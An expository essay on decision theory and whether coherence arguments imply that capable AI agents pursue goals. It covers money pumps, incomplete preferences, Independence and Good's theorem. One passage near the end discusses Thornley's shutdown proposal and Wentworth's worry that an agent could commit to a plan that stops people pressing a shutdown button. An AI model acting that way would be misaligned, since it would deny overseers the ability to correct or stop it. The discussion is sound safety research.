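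James Dreier instead proposes asking Maurice about a choice that nobody could give him, between mountaineering and staying at home as it would be if the alternative were Rome. If Maurice prefers staying at home in this case, the thought of cowardice explains his circular preferences, and they are rational. If he hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or doesn't care how his options relate to each other, they are irrational. Mamou objects that the right question varies from person to person, so we would have to ask each person about every such imaginary choice. His Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice, but hers arise because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She loves skiing more than staying at home, so she fails Maurice's test even though her preferences seem as reasonable as his.

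Fallenstein's definition helps here by tying outcomes to what Herb cares about. If he cares only about his return, his outcomes should include nothing else, and his preferences are inconsistent. If he also cares about what else was on the list, his preferences are consistent but strange. One of these is true of Herb, but we can't tell which from his choices between shares.

### The emptiness objection

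This difficulty became central to a debate about whether a highly capable AI system would have to pursue goals. The objection has five steps:

1. An outcome may be an entire history of the world, including everything the agent does in it.
2. For any behaviour, there is a utility function over histories that gives the highest value to exactly that behaviour.
3. Every agent therefore maximizes expected utility for some function, and we can't infer anything about its behaviour from the fact that it does.
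4. Some behaviour, such as random twitching, has no direction.
5. An agent can therefore maximize expected utility without steering anywhere.

The argument does not refute Fallenstein's claim that any agent with a direction maximizes expected utility, but on this view everything without a direction does too.

The recipe behind step 2 comes from Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, who notes that others had used it before. Take the agent's policy, which specifies an action for every possible history. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy for 100 steps collects 100 points, and any departure from it costs at least one. (If some actions could end the run early, we would also have to cancel all points after a departure, or the agent might gain by departing once and lasting longer.)

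Shah applies the recipe to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated table. Each of them maximizes a utility function. Nobody can cheat them out of anything they want, because they don't seem to want anything. Adding that the agent is intelligent doesn't help, because the robot might contain a system that predicts the world very accurately but has no influence on the twitching. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but he argues that this is a fact about what people build, which we can't derive from a theorem.

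Step 1 is the obvious place to resist the argument. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo (2019) considered alternatives to treating whole histories as outcomes. He was examining Yudkowsky's claim that a sufficiently optimized agent would look consistent to us, because any inconsistency we could spot would cause it a loss it could easily avoid. The theorem concerns preferences at a single moment between outcomes of which only one will occur, but Yudkowsky's claim is about behaviour over time. To apply the theorem over time, we have to decide what the outcomes are at each moment.

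Outcomes could be snapshots, or states of the world at one instant. The utility of a state is then a fixed value plus whatever the agent can expect to gain by acting well from there. This definition counts some behaviour as inconsistent, but it also excludes sensible goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot shows whether they have succeeded, since people may have lost or falsified the records of earlier years. Ngo credits Shah with another example, a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had already played the rest. People who think some acts are wrong whatever their results also care about more than snapshots.

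Defining outcomes as whole histories allows all these goals, but it also allows everything else. Ngo concludes that utility functions over states are too narrow and that those over histories exclude nothing. He has since lost confidence in the two definitions he used but stands by the broad argument.

### A circular trip

Ngo gives the example of an agent that travels in a circle, paying $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. To see how time changes our judgment of this agent, suppose it starts in San Francisco, makes one trip each morning from Monday to Wednesday, and spends the rest of the day where it arrives. Each dollar is worth one unit of utility, and the agent adds up the value of its days.

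If a day in a given city is always worth the same, the trip can't be the best plan. On Monday, the agent could go to whichever city is worth most and stay there. This would cost at most $50 instead of $150, and every day would be worth at least as much as it is on the trip.

Now let the value depend on the day as well as the city.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0 | 0 | 100 |
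| San Jose | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Berkeley | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The circular trip is worth 300 and costs 150, which leaves 150. Staying in San Francisco is worth 100 and costs nothing, and no other plan leaves more than 100, so the circular trip is now the only plan that maximizes utility.

These values could be sensible, since there might be a market in San Jose on Monday, a concert in Berkeley on Tuesday and a party at home on Wednesday. But we filled in the table without knowing any of that. We wrote 100 wherever the agent went and 0 everywhere else, and we could have done the same for any other trip. We also can't use the table to predict where the agent will go on Thursday.

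Even if we leave time out of the description of a state, the agent never returns to quite the same one, as Ngo points out. It is slightly older, has new memories, and may be sunburned. San Francisco after the trip is therefore a different state from San Francisco before it, and no sequence of real choices can prove that an agent's preferences between states are inconsistent. In everyday life we ignore such differences, but the theorem doesn't require an agent to do so. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, we think you are being inconsistent, even though the second outcome also includes the memory of having refused.

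### What the theorem still rules out

The recipe for rationalizing any behaviour applies to agents whose actions lead to known results. In that setting, most of the axioms add no constraints, and an agent only needs a transitive ranking. As Shah acknowledges, the theorem constrains behaviour more when probabilities are involved. In the holiday example, the agent's ranking and a single indifference let us predict all its other choices, and any of them could have proved us wrong.

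But this works only if the same outcomes come up more than once. The Allais choices conflict with expected utility because both pairs offer the same three prizes. If every lottery offered different sums, a person could value $1, $1.01 and $1.02 in any way without their choices ever conflicting with expected utility. The conflict would also disappear if the person chose between A and B on Monday and between C and D on Tuesday, and the value of money could vary freely from day to day.

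The theorem also covers choices that an agent would make but never gets the chance to. We can't usually observe these in people, since asking someone to choose again changes what they know and remember. A computer program is easier to test because we can restart it from a saved copy and offer it B or C instead of A or B. This removes the differences in age and memory that Ngo describes, but the alternatives on offer still differ, so a program with preferences like Herb's could still count as consistent. To call it inconsistent, we have to assume that it doesn't care about the list of alternatives.

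Such assumptions are often easy to justify in a particular case. A biologist studying a bacterium that swims in search of food can assume that energy is limited and that the bacterium has no preference about how it uses energy beyond what that use achieves. Decision theory then makes predictions about how the bacterium will search, which may turn out to be false. Shah objects to inferring that a system has goals merely from its intelligence, without any assumption of this kind.

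### Restricting the utility function

To give the claim content, we therefore have to limit what the utility function may depend on. Suppose the value of a day in each city can depend only on the day of the week. The circular trip is still consistent with such a function, but the agent should now make the trip again if it is in San Francisco the following Monday with the same prices and the same three days ahead. If it stays home instead, the only functions of this kind that fit both choices are those on which it was indifferent between the trip and staying home.

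We always have to exclude complete indifference, because an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can do anything. Whether a class of utility functions constrains an agent depends on both the functions and the actions available to it. Smooth functions of a few lasting quantities, such as money or the number of patients a hospital saves, are a natural choice, but functions that aren't smooth can also constrain an agent. Suppose an agent cares only about the denominator of a fraction in its lowest terms, and prefers larger denominators. It prefers 5/9 to 3/4 and is indifferent between 5/9 and 1/9. If the fraction is its bank balance, knowing this hardly helps us predict what it will buy. But if it can only multiply its balance by other fractions, we can easily predict its choices. Starting from 3/4, it will multiply by 1/5 to get 3/20 rather than by 1/3 to get 1/4.

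Besides a snapshot or a whole history, an outcome can be a summary of a whole history, which is how Fallenstein uses the term. If the goal is that someone reads the book every year, the summary could be a single entry that starts as "yes" and changes permanently to "no" the first year nobody reads it. An agent with this goal cares about only one fact in the history. If it paid to travel in a circle and this made no difference to that entry or to anything else it cared about, it would have wasted money by its own standards. So we can allow goals that extend over time and still find fault with some behaviour, as long as the summary is short.

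The phrase "consistent direction" seems to rely on something like this. We don't normally say that someone is steering if their actions have nothing in common except that they took them. On this reading, Fallenstein's claim has content for agents that care about a limited number of things, and the theorem does not guarantee that any given agent is one of them. Schwarz takes a similar approach to economic models. If he wanted to predict what consumers do, he would keep the simple rule of maximizing expected utility and restrict the utility function, rather than invent new rules for agents who care about things like regret.

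### Utility functions that are worth using

We still need a reason to choose one restriction over another. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez (2019) accepts that every object maximizes some utility function, and suggests asking when it is a good idea to model an object this way. One reason to do so is to save effort. You could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is much quicker to ask what you would do in its position if you wanted to win.

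Another reason is that it makes the description shorter. Suppose you want a computer program that predicts what the twitching robot does. One program could print "twitch" over and over. Another could model the entire world, work out the consequences of every possible movement and select the movement with the highest utility, where the utility is 1 for what the robot actually does and 0 for everything else. The second program is far longer and predicts nothing more. Fernandez proposes that a system's behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it treats the system as maximizing expected utility. The length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount.

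If the travelling agent's table needs a separate column for each day to account for 365 days of travel, it is just a record of the journeys. If seven columns that repeat every week are enough, we can fill them in after the first week and predict the other 358 days. The agent maximizes a utility function in both cases, but only the second function helps us predict what it will do. Lucius Bushnaq treats this as a matter of degree. The less coherently a system acts, the longer the utility function we need to describe it, so expected utility theory does rule things out, though without a sharp boundary.

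Shah objected that if we use this proposal to argue that AI is dangerous, the same argument would apply to laptops. Many people without technical training understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, yet they needn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. This objection weakens the version of the proposal based on effort, which depends on who is predicting. It is less of a problem for the version based on length, since a short program for predicting a laptop would probably not mention desires. Shah also thinks the proposal is compatible with his own view, because it replaces "has a utility function" with "is goal-directed", which is what he wanted people to argue about. That seems right, since Fernandez identifies a stronger claim that has some content but doesn't show that the original claim had any. Researchers have since tried to measure how well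 a goal accounts for behaviour.

### Preferences inside the agent

The emptiness objection rests on the assumption that we learn an agent's preferences from its behaviour. Katja Grace rejects this assumption in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Her example is a bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for less than it had at $5. An observer could always say that the bot wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if the mechanisms inside the bot in fact favour its user having a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and give these aims different weights in different comparisons, then the bot is giving away money for nothing by its own standards.

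To show that such facts can be real, Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple is happy to sit there. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically, but we expect the second one to drive off once the couple settles the argument. In the same way, an agent with conflicting preferences has a reason to change, and the people who build it have a reason to change it. Agents without such conflicts may also have a competitive advantage.

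Grace also objects that even if any behaviour is possible for an expected utility maximizer, it doesn't follow that all behaviour is equally likely. Suppose an agent is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it makes its preferences more consistent, it is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to develop a desire for one particular sequence of trades, or a desire to ride a dolphin. She expects agents that become more consistent to become more goal-directed as well, since wasting less usually makes an agent more effective. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis.

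Training could have a similar effect on AI systems. If designers reward a system for the results it achieves, it will lose reward whenever it goes round in circles, so training should remove most of that behaviour. This is a good reason to expect such a system to care about results, but it depends on how the designers chose the rewards. Designers who rewarded particular actions could produce something different, such as a trading program that makes the most profitable trade if it is legal and otherwise makes none. This program also has a utility function, but one that depends on what the program does as well as on how much it earns.

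It is also unclear how strong the pressure towards consistency is. Grace notes that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, and that her argument may not apply to a creature with no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. Her argument also doesn't apply to strange preferences that are already consistent. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days has no internal conflict to resolve, so any pressure to change would have to come from other people. If its owner refuses to give thirteen blue balls for a red one, and the agent then gives fifteen because it is Tuesday, the two have jointly done worse than they could have, and the owner has a reason to change the agent.

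## Whether avoiding losses requires complete preferences

Grace's gym-membership bot gave away money because its preferences conflicted. According to a well-known argument that generalizes from cases like this, an agent whose choices don't maximize expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, which is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Steve Omohundro applied this argument to AI in 2007, and Yudkowsky and others took it up. If the argument works, any agent that avoids dominated strategies must have a utility function, so we can reach Fallenstein's conclusion without deciding what a direction is.

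### Circular preferences

Johan Gustafsson (2022) begins *Money-Pump Arguments* with a story set in 1955. A dean has offered you a full professorship at $5,000. You would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. You prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. The dean swaps your contract for the assistant post, then the associate post, then the full professorship, taking a $20 bribe each time. You end up with your original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

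This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. If you know the offers in advance, you can avoid the loss. You can predict that you would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave you with the full professorship and $60 less. You prefer the assistant post to that, so you make the first swap, refuse the second, and finish with a job you prefer to your original one.

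Gustafsson rearranges the offers to catch people who think ahead. The dean first offers to let you keep the full professorship for $20. If you refuse, he offers to swap it for the associate post for free, and if you refuse that, for the assistant post. The offers stop once you accept one. You would accept the last offer, because you prefer the assistant post to the full professorship. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and you would take the associate post. That makes the first offer a choice between the associate post and the full professorship less $20, so you pay the $20. You could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing all three offers.

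This argument assumes that which choices are rational now depends only on what you can still get, a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Someone who resolved at the start to refuse every offer, and stuck to it, would keep both the job and the money. Gustafsson objects that this person would prefer the assistant post when the last offer came, and that choosing against your own preference is irrational.

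Gustafsson defends all four axioms in a similar way. The money pump for Independence exploits people who switch from one option to another before they learn the result of a chance event, then pay to switch back afterwards. For Continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. If you won't accept any risk of sudden death for a second candy bar, you will pay the same fixed sum to remove a risk of death whether it is one in a billion or one in a trillion. Someone could therefore take your money in return for almost nothing, but you would still get a slightly lower risk. He concedes that some agents who violate only Continuity can't be forced into a sure loss, which fits Fallenstein's view that a direction doesn't require this axiom.

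The argument against circular preferences does not rely on Completeness, but the arguments for the other three axioms, in the form the theorem requires, do. Transitivity, for example, rules out more than circular preferences. Suppose you are indifferent between one and two lumps of sugar in your coffee, and between two and three, because you can't taste the difference, but you can taste the difference between one and three and prefer three. These preferences aren't circular, but they violate Transitivity. Gustafsson's argument that they are irrational assumes that your preferences are complete. If his argument for Completeness fails, most of his other arguments fail too.

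### What the theorems prove

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that writers on AI had cited in support of the argument and found that none of them proves its conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and similar theorems by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey link axioms to utility functions and don't concern losses. Dutch book arguments show that people whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, but these arguments constrain beliefs rather than preferences. Money-pump arguments concern both preferences and losses, but they aren't theorems, because they depend on debatable assumptions such as Separability.

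The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that avoiding losses requires complete preferences. It applies to an agent that doesn't know its circumstances and has a policy for how to act after each possible observation. According to the theorem, a policy is not dominated by any other if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a positive probability.

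The first umbrella walker illustrates this. Her utilities were 5 for carrying the umbrella, 0 for getting wet and 10 for staying dry without it. Suppose she also has a leaky raincoat, which is worth 4 whether or not it rains. The umbrella dominates the raincoat, so the raincoat isn't the best choice at any probability of rain. Taking the umbrella is best if the probability of rain is above 0.5, and leaving it is best if the probability is lower. Each undominated choice is therefore best at some probability of rain, even though we didn't assume any probabilities to begin with. But we assumed a utility for every act in every kind of weather, and only an agent with complete and transitive preferences has these, so the theorem does not apply to a walker who can't compare getting wet with carrying an umbrella.

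Some readers replied to Thornley that every theorem has assumptions and that informal summaries always leave some out. This is fair, but if a theorem assumes complete preferences, we need a separate reason to believe that capable agents have them.

Even an agent that can rank every outcome can avoid dominated strategies without maximizing expected utility. *Let's look for coherence theorems* describes a game in which you try not to name a secret whole number. You can refuse to play and get nothing. If you play, you lose something by naming the secret number and win something by naming any other. Playing doesn't dominate refusing, because any number you name could be the secret one. But refusing never maximizes expected utility. Suppose losing is a million times as bad as winning is good. Since there are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities add up to 1, some number has a probability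 below one in two million, and naming it has a higher expected utility than refusing. The example depends on having infinitely many numbers. If there were only ten and you thought them equally likely, refusing would maximize your expected utility if you considered losing more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

### Preferential gaps

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. This is a reply to the view that completeness is trivial because an agent with two options has to do something. On that view, an agent that always picks the same option seems to prefer it, and one that sometimes picks each seems to be indifferent.

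Suppose you can have either of two pots, each containing ten dollar bills. You are indifferent, and if someone adds a dollar to one pot, you will prefer that pot. Now suppose you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album. You may again have no preference, and you might still have none if someone added a dollar to the egg. This is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains after a small improvement to one of the options. If you thought the egg was exactly as good as the album, you would have to think the egg with a dollar was better than the album.

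*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (Duarte, 2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who considered Completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He thought it was inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as an ideal.

You have a gap between the egg and the album only if you would still have no verdict after comparing them. Gustafsson points out that a calculator stores a method for adding numbers, not the sum of every pair. In the same way, an agent can have complete preferences without having considered every pair of options, as long as it would reach a verdict on any pair it compared.

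People with a gap in their preferences may choose the egg one day and the album the next. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon show in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that they will look irrational to an observer who assumes their preferences are complete. This matters for chatbots because developers often train them on judgments from people who have to pick one of two answers, even if they find the answers incomparable.

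### A money pump for gaps

Suppose you own the egg, and a dealer offers to swap it for the album. If you accept, he will offer to swap them back if you pay him a dollar. You have no preference between the egg and the album, so you might accept the first swap. You also have no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar, so you might accept the second. You would then have the egg again but be a dollar poorer than if you had refused the first swap.

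A is the egg, A− is the egg minus a dollar, and B is the album. You prefer A to A−, but you have a gap between B and each of them.

| | Refuse the swap | Accept the swap |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | keep A | get B and go on to the second offer |
| Second offer | keep B | get A− |

You don't have to accept both swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. If you gave up the egg for the album, the policy rules out taking the egg less a dollar, so you keep the album. You end up with the egg or the album, and you could not have had anything you prefer to either. Keeping the album doesn't go against your preferences, because you have no preference between it and the egg less a dollar.

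Thornley proves that the policy will never force you to take something you like less, as long as your strict preferences are transitive, you know which offers are coming, and you can predict your own choices. Suppose the second offer were instead a choice between the egg less a dollar and a chipped vase, and you preferred the egg less a dollar. If you had turned down the egg, the policy would leave you with the vase. But you prefer the egg to the egg less a dollar, so by transitivity you also prefer it to the vase. You would have foreseen that turning down the egg would leave you with something worse, and kept it.

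Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump doesn't force anyone to lose money. He thinks the mistake is accepting the first swap, since it can't lead to anything you prefer to the egg and might lead to something worse. He then designs a pump that works on people who are cautious in this way. In this pump, the dealer makes up to four offers and stops as soon as you accept one.

| Offer | What you get if you accept |
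|---|---|
| 1 | the egg less $1 |
| 2 | the egg less $2 |
| 3 | the album |
| 4 | the album less $1 |
| Refuse all four | the egg |

At the fourth offer, you might choose either the egg or the album less a dollar. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave you with the album less a dollar and can't get you anything you prefer to the album, so if you are cautious, you accept the album. That makes the second offer a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and you might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave you with the egg less $2 and can't get you anything you prefer to the egg less $1, so if you are cautious, you pay a dollar to keep the egg, when you could have kept it for free.

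Thornley's policy also works here. After refusing the album, you won't accept the album less a dollar, and after refusing to pay $1 for the egg, you won't pay $2. So refusing the first offer can only lead to the egg or the album, and you no longer have a reason to pay.

### Whether a direction can depend on the past

Suppose two people with the same preferences each choose between the album and the egg less a dollar. One has just turned down the egg, and the other never had the chance to own it. Thornley's policy violates Separability because it requires the first person to take the album but lets the second take either. Gustafsson regards this as a version of the sunk-cost fallacy, since neither person can now get the egg for free. He thinks someone who turns down the egg and ends up with the egg less a dollar should regret turning it down, not the later choice.

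Fallenstein has a similar concern about people who violate Independence. Suppose someone pays a penny at 11:59 to switch from option A to option B, and a penny at 12:01 to switch back. They could avoid this loss by letting their choice at 12:01 depend on whether they had a chance to choose at 11:59. Fallenstein accepts that this might prevent the loss, but doubts that the person would be steering in a consistent direction. If they want to save as many lives as possible and the options are rescue plans, it is hard to see how the better plan at 12:01 could depend on what they could have done at 11:59.

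This objection is weaker against Thornley's policy. At 12:01, the person prefers to switch back and has to override that preference to avoid a loss. The owner of the album has no preference to override, because they don't prefer either the album or the egg less a dollar to the other, whatever happened earlier. They only use the past to settle a choice that they would otherwise have to settle by habit or by tossing a coin. So Thornley holds that the agent loses nothing by following the policy.

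Gustafsson can reply that if neither option is better, taking the egg less a dollar is not a mistake at that moment, so it is unclear why the agent would have to follow the policy. This is a serious objection to a claim about what rationality requires, but Thornley is asking what advanced AI systems will do. An agent that follows the policy avoids losses, whether or not abandoning it would be irrational.

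Thornley therefore seems right that agents can have gaps in their preferences without wasting anything. This doesn't show that such agents have a direction in Fallenstein's sense, which requires them to rank all outcomes from best to worst. But Fallenstein calls this requirement reasonable without arguing for it, so we need to look at how an agent with gaps steers.

### More than one utility function

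A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. The agent prefers one lottery to another if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set and higher under at least one. Duarte uses a theorem of this kind, with axioms similar to von Neumann and Morgenstern's but without Completeness. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) extends the idea to agents whose probabilities are also imprecise.

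Suppose you could get the egg, the album or nothing, and that two functions represent your preferences. One reflects how much you value rare objects and the other how much you value family mementos.

| | Egg | Album | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare objects | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mementos | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

The functions rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, so you have no preference between them. A gamble with a 95% chance of the egg and a 5% chance of nothing has an expected utility of 0.95 for rare objects and 0.57 for mementos. Both are lower than the egg's utilities, so you prefer the egg to the gamble. But the gamble is still better than the album for rare objects and worse for mementos, so you have no preference between the gamble and the album. You start to prefer the album only once the chance of the egg falls to 60%.

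No single utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to give the egg a higher expected utility than a 95% chance of the egg, yet give the album the same expected utility as both.

Each function is an arrow in the triangle of lotteries, and these two arrows are about 47 degrees apart. You prefer to take a step from one lottery to another if the step is within 90 degrees of both arrows. These steps cover 133 degrees, and the opposite steps, which you want to avoid, cover another 133. You have no preference about steps in the remaining 94 degrees. With a single utility function, you would lack a preference only about steps along your lines of indifference.

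If a lottery is better according to both functions, it is also better according to any weighted average of them. We can therefore add all these averages to the set without changing your preferences. Your direction is then an arc of the circle instead of a single point. You are like a captain with orders to sail somewhere between north and northeast, who has a choice of courses but will never sail south. This is less definite than what Fallenstein meant by a direction, but it still rules out much behaviour.

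### Whether gaps last

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences can do better by making them more complete. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. They both think cheese is worst and sausage is best, but disagree about some of the toppings in between.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
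|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two. Suppose a fair coin decides whether they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, or start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John would veto the first swap and David would veto the second. These are their average utilities for each possible plan:

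| Plan | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both swaps | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If they sign a contract to accept both swaps, they both do better on average than if they keep their vetoes. They have anchovy half the time either way, but the other half they have pepperoni instead of mushroom. If one swap were more likely than the other, they could still balance the two by giving up their vetoes only some of the time. Under the contract, they act as if they ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so their preferences between these toppings are complete. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with the same gaps in its preferences would also want to complete them.

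Thornley replied that the pair incur the loss because they consider each swap in isolation. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent rejects any plan if another available plan is at least as good according to all of the agent's utility functions and better according to at least one. The agent may choose any remaining plan. In the example, the rule excludes refusing both swaps but allows the other three plans. The pair can avoid the loss by planning ahead, without deciding how anchovy compares with anything else.

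Wentworth objected that agents seldom know which trades they will get to make. Thornley answered that they only need to know how likely the trades are. Suppose David and John have mushroom, can swap it for anchovy, and think there is a 50% chance that they can later swap anchovy for pepperoni. If they plan to make the later swap when they can, accepting anchovy now gives them an even chance of ending up with anchovy or pepperoni. That chance is worth 2.5 to David and 2 to John, while mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John, so they should accept. If pepperoni were less likely, accepting would be worse for John than keeping mushroom, so the pair would have no preference and could do either.

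In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen proved a more general result. Under his rule, an agent can follow any plan still available unless it is worse than another plan that is available now or was available earlier. An agent that follows this rule never ends up with a plan that is worse than one it could have followed, however many choices it faces. The result also covers chance events, but if the agent only looks ahead from where it is, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This restriction isn't needed if the agent also predicts its later choices and works backwards from them.

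An agent that follows such a rule might gradually lose the gaps in its preferences. Suppose you choose the album over the egg, and the dealer then unexpectedly offers you the egg less a dollar for the album. You have to refuse, as if you preferred the album. Petersen shows that this can happen only when the agent discovers options it hadn't considered, and only up to a limit. If the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare two options only when they are in the same class, then it can always choose freely between at least as many options as there are classes. For example, if the classes are eggs, albums and violins, you can always choose freely between the best egg, the best album and the best violin.

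Wentworth replied that the agent completes its preferences at the start. It picks one acceptable plan and from then on behaves as though it preferred that plan. Petersen answered that we can't infer a preference from such a choice. An agent offered the egg, the egg with a dollar or the album might take the album today and the egg with a dollar tomorrow.

They are both partly right. In the pizza example, accepting both swaps is the best plan if we give David's and John's utilities equal weight. Accepting only anchovy is best if we give David much more weight, and accepting only pepperoni is best if we give John much more. If an agent has finitely many plans and can choose between them at random, every undominated plan maximizes some weighted average of its utility functions. A weighted average of utility functions is also a utility function, so the agent will act like an expected utility maximizer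 for as long as it follows the plan. Fallenstein imagines an ideal agent that decides in advance what it would do in every possible situation, and so makes only one choice. If this agent had gaps in its preferences, it would still act as if it maximized a single utility function. But we couldn't work out which one from its preferences, and before it chose, it wouldn't give up anything to get one acceptable plan instead of another.

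Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that John and David are shortsighted when they trade but look ahead when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this combination could arise if a designer or a training process shapes an agent that doesn't plan ahead itself. Thornley accepts that such an agent might end up with complete preferences. But he denies that it would complete them to avoid losses, because an agent that can foresee a loss can avoid it even if its preferences remain incomplete.

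The dispute matters for an AI safety proposal in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), where Thornley suggests training agents to have preference gaps between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, so that they neither resist shutdown nor seek it. Wentworth worries that such an agent could choose a plan at the start that involves stopping people from pressing the shutdown button, and then stick to it. Petersen agrees that gaps alone would not prevent this, but says Thornley's proposal also relies on further conditions on how the agent chooses between lotteries.

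## Risk, the Independence axiom and the value of evidence

An agent can rank every lottery from best to worst and still have no utility function. People who make the Allais choices, A over B and D over C, may be an example, because they violate Independence. Fallenstein defends the axiom by comparing it to a rule about belief. The two are closely connected, because Independence also determines whether an agent should always want free evidence before acting.

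### A rule about evidence, applied to actions

Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain, and a forecast is right 80% of the time whether or not it rains. It predicts rain with a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. If it predicts rain, the chance of rain rises to 0.24/0.38, or about 63%. If it predicts dry weather, the chance falls to 0.06/0.62, or about 10%. The average of these two chances, weighted by the probability of each forecast, is the original 30%.

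This works for any evidence, because the probability of a claim is always the average of its probabilities after each possible result. So you can't expect evidence to raise your confidence whatever the result. If every possible forecast would make you more confident of rain, you should already be more confident.

Fallenstein reads Independence as the same rule applied to actions. If one result of an experiment would make an action more attractive than it seems now, and the other result would leave it no less attractive, you should already find it more attractive. People who make the Allais choices break this rule. If they learned that they were in the 89% of cases where their choice makes no difference, they should be indifferent between the options. If they learned that they weren't, they would face the same choice in both pairs, and one of their two original choices would conflict with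 whichever option they then preferred.

Leonard Savage's theory, which doesn't assume that probabilities are given in advance, has its own version of Independence, the Sure-Thing Principle. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, retells the story Savage used to introduce it. A businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Democrat would win the next presidential election, and also if he knew that the Republican would. Savage concluded that the businessman should buy it without waiting to find out who wins.

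The comparison makes Independence attractive but doesn't prove it. The rule about belief follows from the laws of probability, while the rule about actions follows if an action's value is the average of its values after each possible result, as it is in expected utility. Someone who rejects Independence denies that value works this way and thinks that whether a risk is worth taking in one case can depend on what they would get in the others.

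### Good's theorem

The philosopher A. J. Ayer once asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good answered with a short proof that an agent who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by getting free evidence before she acts. She expects to do better if the evidence might change what she does. Pettigrew credits the result to Janina Hosiasson, who published it in 1931, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched a version of it.

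Suppose a walker can hear the forecast before she decides whether to take an umbrella. Taking the umbrella has utility 0.6 whatever the weather. Leaving it has utility 1 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. Without the forecast, leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7, so she leaves it. The table divides each option's expected utility between the two possible forecasts.

| | Rain forecast | Dry weather forecast | Total |
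|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 0.38 × 0.6 = 0.228 | 0.62 × 0.6 = 0.372 | 0.600 |
| Leave umbrella | 0.14 × 1 = 0.140 | 0.56 × 1 = 0.560 | 0.700 |

The 0.14 is the probability that the forecast predicts rain but the day is dry, and the 0.56 is the probability that it correctly predicts a dry day. If the walker decides now, she has to choose a whole row, and the better row is worth 0.7. If she waits for the forecast, she can choose the larger number in each column. She takes the umbrella if the forecast predicts rain and leaves it otherwise, which gives her 0.228 + 0.560 = 0.788.

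The general proof works in the same way. Let a be an act, s a state of the world and e a possible piece of evidence. The two expected utilities are:

Deciding now: max over a of Σₑ Σₛ P(e and s) × u(a, s)

Deciding after the evidence: Σₑ max over a of Σₛ P(e and s) × u(a, s)

After seeing e, the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility given e. Multiplying these expected utilities by P(e) doesn't change which act is best, and it turns P(s given e) into P(e and s), which gives the second formula. The formulas differ only in whether we choose the act before or after adding up the columns. The best entry in each column is at least as large as that column's entry in any one row, so the second total can't be smaller than the first.

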